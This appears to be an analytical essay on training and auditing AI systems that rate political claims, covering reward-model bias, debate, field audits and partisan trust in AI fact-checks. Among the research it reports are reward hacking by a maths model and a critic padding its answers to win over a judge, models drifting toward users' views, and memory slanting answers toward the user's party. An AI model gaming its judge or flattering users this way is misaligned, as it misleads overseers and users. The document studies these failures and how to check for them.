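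Left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered three sizes of model and four collections, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements did better on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open. They suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones might share some feature of style, such as more negative words. A simple program that looked only at short runs of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four collections, so style explains at most part of the result.

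The result shows that developers can train a model on uncontroversial facts and get a political preference as a by-product. It doesn't show that the left is more accurate, because many of the paired statements were policy stances, which aren't true or false in the way a statement about chemistry is.

These were small models by today's standards, but later work suggests where the preference may have come from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built from two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical scoring data. They rewarded different values, and the differences matched those between the original language models. A reward model therefore starts with leanings from its base model's training text, and the human scores only partly overwrite them.

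Larger models may have stronger political leanings. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models, especially the larger ones, agreed most with left-leaning parties, and their answers also depended on the language of the questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to have good values will inevitably lean left. That claim seems too strong, given the results on taxes and the death penalty and the studies the paper itself cites, in which models leaned left on some topics and right on others.

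Developers can check for this problem before they use a reward model. They could take pairs of claims that a careful panel found equally accurate, one that pleases each party, and compare the rewards the model gives them. If the claims that please one party consistently got higher rewards, developers could add labelled claims on those subjects and retrain the model.

### Answers that satisfy the judge without being true

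A reward model's errors do more damage as training goes on, because the language model keeps trying new answers and repeats whatever scores well. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in an experiment at Google DeepMind, where a language model solved maths problems and a weaker AI model judged the solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. As training continued, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The judge itself was unchanged, but it became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones because the wrong ones had become more convincing.

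Developers who saw only the rewards would have thought training was going well. In maths, they can check the answers and stop when accuracy peaks, but disputed political claims have no answer key, so developers could easily train past the peak without noticing.

On political subjects, a model might learn to cite four studies for every claim because hurried scorers seldom open them. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* mentions early signs that training on human judgements was breaking down in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and cited sources for its answers. Models have since become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, argued for policies they had researched in advance, and AI shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The experiment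 measured opinions about policy, not belief in falsehoods, but a system that persuasive could probably also persuade a tired scorer.

Hilton suggested that 99.9% of the claims a truthful model makes without hedging should be free of negligent falsehoods, which allows ten failures in 10,000 claims. Scorers who make 500 errors in 10,000 couldn't tell whether a model had met that target, let alone train it to do so. Developers would need a much more careful panel to judge a smaller random sample of claims.

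### Slant made of true statements

A model can pass every accuracy check and still favour one side through what it emphasises. Suppose it answers 100 questions about claims that please Party A and 100 about claims that please Party B, and the evidence is equally strong for both sets. It adds a caveat to 30 answers in the first set and 60 in the second. Each caveat is true and defensible, so scoring the answers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

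*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) measured this kind of slant by giving models the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. An AI judge compared how the two answers were framed and rated how helpful each was. For example, when asked to criticize two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered a narrower critique with many qualifications. On a scale where 100% means consistent framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest-scoring commercial model, 47.4%.

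They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For each topic, they wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the AI judge scored the model's answers highest when they fell midway between the two. Rewarding balance alone would have taught the model to be evasive, so they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, which meant unhelpful answers earned little or nothing, however balanced they were. After training on roughly 1,000 prompts, the model's consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%.

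This is encouraging because the training was cheap and the improvement was large. But the scores come from an AI judge, and people in both parties might disagree with it about what counts as slanted. The midpoint between two parties' positions can also be false, so developers should use this reward, like bridging, only on answers that have already passed an accuracy check. Consistency would then mean applying the same standard to evidence of the same strength, even if one party's claims get more caveats because more of them are doubtful.

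### Claims the judges cannot check

As AI systems improve, they will make claims that no panel could have worked out. A model might reanalyse the data from 300 minimum wage studies and conclude that the effect on jobs depends mainly on local rents. A panel with one afternoon to check this claim can't tell whether it is right. If the panel marks it as uncertain, the model learns to leave out its best findings. Judging the claim by how plausible it sounds would teach the model to make plausible-sounding claims, whether or not they are true.

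The obvious remedy is to give the judges AI assistance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an AI fact-checker with a search engine that was more accurate overall than a typical human rater. The paper looks at using the AI's verdict where it was likely to do better than people, and giving people AI assistance with the remaining cases. It notes that people find it hard to add anything when the AI alone is better than they are.

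Evans and colleagues suggest doing this in stages, with each new model learning from people assisted by copies of the previous one. The judges would then improve as the models do. But a slant in one model could influence the verdicts used to train the next, just as a captured board's precedents remain in force after the board is gone.

Debate is the best-known form of AI assistance. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

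*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to a divided public. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims about the disease before and after talking to two debaters or one adviser. The table shows how often they were right.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
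|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, which is what a procedure for opposed parties would need. Among sceptics, though, its advantage over the single adviser could easily be due to chance. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right, only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end. Even after a debate, the judges were wrong 30% of the time, so using one person's verdict as a training label would add a great deal of error.

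A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. It was designed so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference. A weighted vote among several judges was most accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. With only two possible answers, 57.6% is not much better than guessing, but it is a clear improvement for a group in which many began with a mistaken belief.

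Carro and colleagues also found a reason to mix the members of a panel. When similar members discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, the minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

Replacing the human judges with AI would be much cheaper, but the results were inconsistent. When the AI judges had a debate to read, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance.

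Debate can also reduce reward hacking. In one version of their maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic that earned rewards by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy with the critic peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when they trained the model on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. But the critic also exploited the judge by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which they acknowledge can leave too little room for a good objection.

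It is unclear whether debate will keep working as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate succeeded most often, but all four did worse as the AI system became stronger relative to its overseer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that a debater's presentation style alone moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the debater's side, whether or not that side was right.

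None of these experiments tested claims about ordinary party politics, though the claims about COVID-19 come closest. Researchers could have Republicans and Democrats judge debates about claims that official figures will settle a few months later. Debate would be worth building into a procedure if it made both groups more accurate on claims they wanted to be false.

### Carrying out the procedure in the open

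Training on verdicts has a drawback that better judges can't remove. Whatever the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read, so a sceptical user has to take its compliance on trust. The alternative is to have the model carry out the procedure each time it answers and publish every step. For the earlier claim "The governor cut school funding", the record might contain:

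1. The two readings and their weights, with a link to the survey that measured them.
2. The evidence, with links to the state budget for both years, the inflation rate and the figures for each district.
3. The accuracy score for each reading, with a reason. "Fewer dollars" scores only 0.2, for instance, because total spending rose and only a few districts got less.
4. The weighted total, which is 0.41.

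A model trained on verdicts might give the same 0.41, but a critic could only agree or disagree with it. With the record, she can look up the budget, object to the survey or enter her own weights, and she can point to any mistake the model has made.

More steps also mean more chances for error. If each of the four steps is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the whole record is right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A trained model that went straight to the verdict might do better. But with a record, outsiders can find errors and developers can fix the step that causes them. If volunteers checked 500 steps drawn at random and found 15 mistakes, they would estimate the error rate per step at 3%, give or take about 1.5 points.

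The largest test of whether language models can do this sort of work had ambiguous results. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims on its six-point scale. Each model received an F1 score for each rating, calculated as 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is how often the model was right when it used that rating, and R is how often the model used that rating when PolitiFact did. A perfect model would average 1 across the six ratings.

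Standard models working from memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's models, which rarely cited anything. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it. Their test doesn't establish this, because a model could score very well by copying PolitiFact's verdict. Every summary ended with the verdict, and the right summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time. Web search had a similar problem, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The results show that models can find and repeat an existing verdict, which is useful when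 a jury has already ruled on a claim, but not how well they would judge a new claim. A better test would supply the budget tables and studies that the fact-checkers used, but not the fact-checkers' articles.

The low scores from memory are also hard to interpret. Human fact-checkers often disagree about the middle of the scale, so a model could judge a claim sensibly and still miss PolitiFact's exact rating. And the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose correctly about 85% of the time before it read a debate, though choosing between two statements about technology is easier than choosing among six political ratings.

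In the same test, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources that the searching models cited had good credibility ratings, but they leaned left overall, even without PolitiFact. Publishing the sources would let a conservative critic see this lean and ask whether other sources would have changed the verdict. The procedure could require the model to search separately for the best evidence on each side.

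A published record is only useful if it describes what produced the verdict. Evans and colleagues warn that an AI system's explanation may be a justification made up afterwards. Developers can make this less likely by running each step separately and giving it only the previous step's result. The step that scores the evidence would then never receive the governor's name or party. Outsiders could test whether the record is accurate by changing one input, such as the budget total, and running the later steps again. If the verdict stayed the same whatever the total was, the record would not describe how the system reached it.

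Users also need protection from being misled by a persuasive record. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser, and that such people often make mistakes because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. A second model could therefore write the strongest short objection to each verdict, and users would see the objection alongside the verdict.

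The full procedure takes time and computing power, so developers would probably reserve it for disputed claims and rely on training for everyday answers. If they combined the two by rewarding a model whenever checkers approved its records, the model could learn to write records that pass inspection, with tidy steps and respectable sources, whether or not the verdict was right.

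## Checking the finished system and whether both sides accept its verdicts

Once a developer releases a system that is supposed to follow the procedure, outsiders need to check whether its verdicts match those the procedure would give (compliance) and whether people in both parties believe the verdicts, including ones they dislike (acceptance). A system could pass either check and fail the other, so each needs its own tests.

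### How many questions a rare fault takes

The simplest compliance test is to give the system claims that a jury has already judged and count how often its verdict differs. The number of claims needed depends on how rare a fault the testers want to find. If the system goes wrong in a share p of its answers, the chance that n random questions reveal at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, testing the system with 100 questions gives a 10% chance of finding it, 1,000 questions give 63%, and 3,000 give 95%.

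By the same arithmetic, testers who find no faults in n answers can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3 ÷ n. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tried 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time. Even if those prompts were a perfect sample of real use, the model could still fail as often as once in 200.

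Showing which side the faults hurt more takes far more questions. If a system wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 true claims that please Democrats and 2 in 1,000 that please Republicans, testers would need about 23,500 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No jury could judge that many, so cheaper graders would have to do most of the grading, and their mistakes would obscure the system's faults. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 answers, while a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only three real faults. People can easily recheck 33 flagged answers, but they won't see any faults the grader missed.

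Testers can save a lot of effort by looking where faults are likely. Suppose 1% of users' questions concern elections and the system gets 10% of those wrong. The overall fault rate is again one in 1,000, but 29 election questions are enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault. But somebody has to guess where to look, and partisans will guess differently. An auditor could let representatives of each party nominate some of the subjects and draw the rest at random.

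### Whether the tested system is the one people use

Most auditors send their questions through an API, a connection that lets programmers use a model directly. Consumer apps add standing instructions, tools such as web search and often a memory of the user's earlier conversations, which can completely change the results. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by Convovo, an AI research and design studio, of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. When told through the API to name one candidate without hedging, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined the same request, although the study's leader said that simple prompts could get around these refusals.

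The API version can also be better than the product. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied Grok and Perplexity, chatbots that reply on X when users ask them to check a post. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A certificate based on the API would therefore have overstated the quality of the verdicts people were reading on X.

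A field audit avoids this problem by going through users' own accounts. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran one with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, from 31 October to 3 November 2026. A browser extension sent each question four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and memory setting stay the same, and the repeats measured how much. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

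Memory had a small effect on slant. An answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers under the same setting did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The answer with memory was more favourable to the user's party by a point or more in 19% of comparisons, and less favourable by that much in 14%.

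The effect was larger for local election news, such as what happened at a rally. On those questions, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers under the same setting. The researchers found no matching change in tone or in the political lean of the sites ChatGPT cited, so the slant probably comes from emphasis.

These results are preliminary, and AI judges could share a blind spot, but one sign of the shift doesn't depend on them. For Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% when memory was turned on. The share did not clearly change for Republican users.

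Even a small shift is a problem for a factual-accuracy procedure, because it is supposed to give everyone the same verdict. Personalisation could reasonably change the examples or the reading level, but not the score. Auditors could check this by sending the same claim from accounts with Republican and Democratic histories. In its report on an MIT study of 16 million election answers, Fortune (2025) quotes a researcher named Cen, who recommends a fairly generic first answer that the user can then shape through conversation. A system could do this by leaving memory off until it has given its verdict.

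Audits can also go out of date quickly. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports a repeat audit with 167 users about a week after the vote. When users named a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the suggested candidates were Democrats, and suggestions were equally common with memory on and off.

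Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles official voting information, but afterwards none did. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the new questions caused the change. Either way, someone who relied on the first audit would have been wrong about the system less than two weeks later.

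Auditors could keep up with such changes by sending questions every day from ordinary accounts. With 100 questions a day, a new fault that affects 1% of answers has a 63% chance of showing up on the first day and 95% by the end of the third. The developer must not be able to recognise the questions, or it could make the system behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions.

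If a developer gives auditors a copy of the model, the auditors can compare it with the public service as the Princeton researchers compared memory settings. If an answer from the copy and one from the service usually differ more than two answers from the copy do, the two systems are not the same. Developers could offer stronger proof by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model and its instructions, which would change if anyone altered either. Users would still need to know that the company's servers were running the version with that fingerprint. Some computer chips can certify this, but the certificate wouldn't cover the web pages the system searches, which change all the time.

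### What the audits count as neutral

Most published audits measure political slant, not compliance with a written procedure, and their results conflict. In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models about 30 political questions through their APIs and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. On this measure, a model is neutral if it gives both.

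The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Grok 4.3's answers varied the most. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that 40% were only left-leaning, 33% were only right-leaning, and 27% gave both sides.

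A thirty-word answer has little room for a second side, and Anthropic's spokesman said that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The Post had put every question to every model five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results also depend on the choice of questions. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour. It isn't obvious that a conservative would feel slighted because the other five models gave no such argument.

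The Post took its questions from a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which the public judged the answers. As in Stray's maximum equal approval, an answer's neutrality depends on how people on both sides see it. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Since Democrats saw the slant too, Republican sensitivity can't fully explain the result.

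Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less bias and were more likely to trust the answers. DeepSeek's models came out roughly neutral in this study, but a later DeepSeek model was one of the most slanted in the Post's test. The newer model may really be more slanted, or the 30-word limit may have removed the qualifications that made the older ones seem fair.

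AI companies have their own measures, with AI models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
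- covering one side selectively
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and a moderate amount on charged ones, where liberal prompts produced more bias than conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But that total includes recipes, code and everything else people ask for. If one response in 200 is about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out web search, so it doesn't test whether ChatGPT picks its sources fairly.

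Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) treats a model as even-handed if it helps both sides equally well. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, and each pair approaches one topic from opposite political positions. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison slightly favours Claude because it ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

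Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample as a check, the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But AI graders may agree because they share assumptions that people in one of the parties would reject. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes an important disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said the issue was complex and people saw it differently, while Claude failed such pairs. A conservative who asked for an argument and got a remark about complexity would probably agree with Claude.

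The measures conflict most clearly when two tests cover the same models. Vetto, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which an AI model played a user with particular political views. Four AI judges scored the conversations against 11 criteria. One company's own benchmark is weak evidence, but its results contrast sharply with the Post's.

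| Model | Answers that gave both sides (Schaul) | Conversations that passed (Vetto) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 27% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 34% |

Gemini came first in one test and last in the other. In the long conversations, models most often failed by drifting towards the user's opinions under sustained pressure, which a test of single short answers can't detect. A government agency that had to buy a neutral model could choose Gemini or rule it out, depending on which test it relied on. Developers can also publish whichever measure makes their model look better, unless auditors and both parties have agreed on one in advance.

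### Why balance is not accuracy

A model could do well on most of these measures and still give false answers. If it argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't, it would score perfectly for even-handedness on that pair. The Decoder raises a similar objection to the Post's test, arguing that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so a model could add a conservative argument only by casting doubt on the facts. Hall accepts that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong. Balance is a better standard for most of the topics in his study, such as the death penalty, because they depend heavily on values.

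Tests of factual accuracy give different results from tests of slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The error rate per claim may be much lower, because a long answer makes many claims. If each answer makes 20 claims and each claim is 98% likely to be right, about a third of the answers will contain an error. Even so, a 2% error rate per claim is 20 times what Hilton's target of 99.9% allows.

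An accurate system may also have to rule against one party more often than the other. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds have shown the same pattern. This could reflect real differences in accuracy, a bias that all these judges share, or both.

Requiring the system to reject equal numbers of claims from each party would create errors. Suppose a jury finds 400 false claims among 1,000 from Party A and 250 among 1,000 from Party B. A system that rejects 325 from each party must accept at least 75 of Party A's false claims and reject at least 75 of Party B's true ones. Auditors should instead compare the parties' error rates, which are the share of each party's true claims that the system rejects and the share of each party's false claims that it accepts.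 These comparisons will be unfair if the jury is biased.

### Do conservatives respond to AI fact-checks?

A system could pass every compliance test and still have little effect if one party ignored it. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news posts, some with a fact-check attributed to a person or to AI. AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both kinds and often paid more attention to the news source's reputation. These results do not show that conservatives ignore AI fact-checks, only that AI had no advantage over people in convincing them.

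The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* reports a more hopeful result from Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor. They showed people a false post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that made one of the parties look bad, followed by a correction citing either human scientists or AI. People found the post more credible when it attacked the other party. They judged the correction in a less partisan way when it cited AI, and corrections citing AI also reduced their trust in stories that helped their own side.

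Hegemann's experiment is even more favourable to AI, because only the AI labels, and not those from independent fact-checkers, reliably reduced Republicans' engagement with false posts. However, she also mentions a 2020 study in which AI made Republicans more likely to share false information.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Human fact-checks widened by 18 percentage points the gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones. Checks by ChatGPT 3.5 made no significant difference. The model identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four of them false and was unsure about the rest. This poor accuracy probably explains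 the result more than people's attitudes to AI do.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Participants in the Colorado experiments, which compared AI with people, answered questions about belief, while those in the Florida experiment answered questions about credibility. Hegemann recorded reactions, comments and reposts, which can change while beliefs stay the same. Her participants were all Republicans, so her results can't show whether Democrats respond more. If the 370 people in the Colorado experiments were evenly divided by country and politics, each group had only about 90 members, too few to detect modest differences reliably.

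Attitudes to AI have also changed. In 2020, few people had used a chatbot, and an "AI" label meant unfamiliar software. People now know particular systems, some of which have political reputations. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and for Perplexity it was the other way round.

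Conservatives seem to respond to AI fact-checks, but any advantage AI has over human fact-checkers may not last. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had told people it was biased against their party. Politicians already make such accusations, so a procedure that relied on AI seeming impartial could lose much of its influence in a single campaign.

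People's choice of fact-checker may be a bigger obstacle than their reaction to its verdicts. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from GPT-5.1 by giving them different instructions and news sources. In the first of two experiments, 412 people used both. Correct verdicts generally moved their trust in headlines in the right direction, even when the chatbot leaned the other way. The main exception was that people gained less trust in a true headline when both it and the chatbot were far from their own politics.

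In the second experiment, 293 people could choose a chatbot, and 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Many of them would probably have accepted corrections from the chatbot they avoided. Putting verdicts where both sides already look, such as under a post or in search results, might therefore help more than making them more persuasive.

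### Trust and persuasion

Trust is a willingness to rely on a verdict without following the argument. People who don't trust whoever produced a verdict can still change their minds after reading it, because its argument, good or bad, can persuade them.

The experiments by He and colleagues show the danger of trusting a chatbot's verdicts, because both chatbots sometimes made mistakes. In the first experiment, a correct verdict on a true headline raised people's trust in it by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and an incorrect verdict lowered it by 0.96 points, so wrong verdicts swayed people about as much as right ones. On false headlines, wrong verdicts had less effect, raising trust by 0.45 points, while correct ones lowered it by 0.78. The chatbots did more good than harm only because they were right at least 80% of the time. If they had been right half the time, the average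 gain in trust in true headlines would have been close to zero.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was encouraging because many people had thought such beliefs were almost immune to evidence. But a preliminary 2026 study by Costello and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that language models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at decreasing it.

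In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the training methods and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive chatbots filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A developer who rewarded a system for getting both parties to accept its verdicts could also make it less accurate.

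Researchers can separate trust from persuasion by including some wrong verdicts and telling participants afterwards which ones they were. All participants would see the verdict, and some would also see the published record of how the system reached it. The invented figures below show the share of people who accept a verdict in each case.

| Verdict | Shown alone | With a useful record | With a merely persuasive record |
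|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Wrong | 50% | 30% | 65% |

The column for verdicts shown alone measures trust. A useful record helps readers accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones, while a merely persuasive record makes them accept more of both. Researchers therefore need to include wrong verdicts in the experiment to distinguish the two kinds of record.

People's behaviour outside experiments is also evidence. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, even though most Americans say they have little trust in chatbots. Indicator reports that a separate paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from the earlier trend. Convenience may explain much of this, so repeat use after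 an unwelcome verdict would be better evidence of acceptance.

Some users who don't come back may have left to find a chatbot that agrees with them, and on X they would have had a fair chance of finding one. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%.
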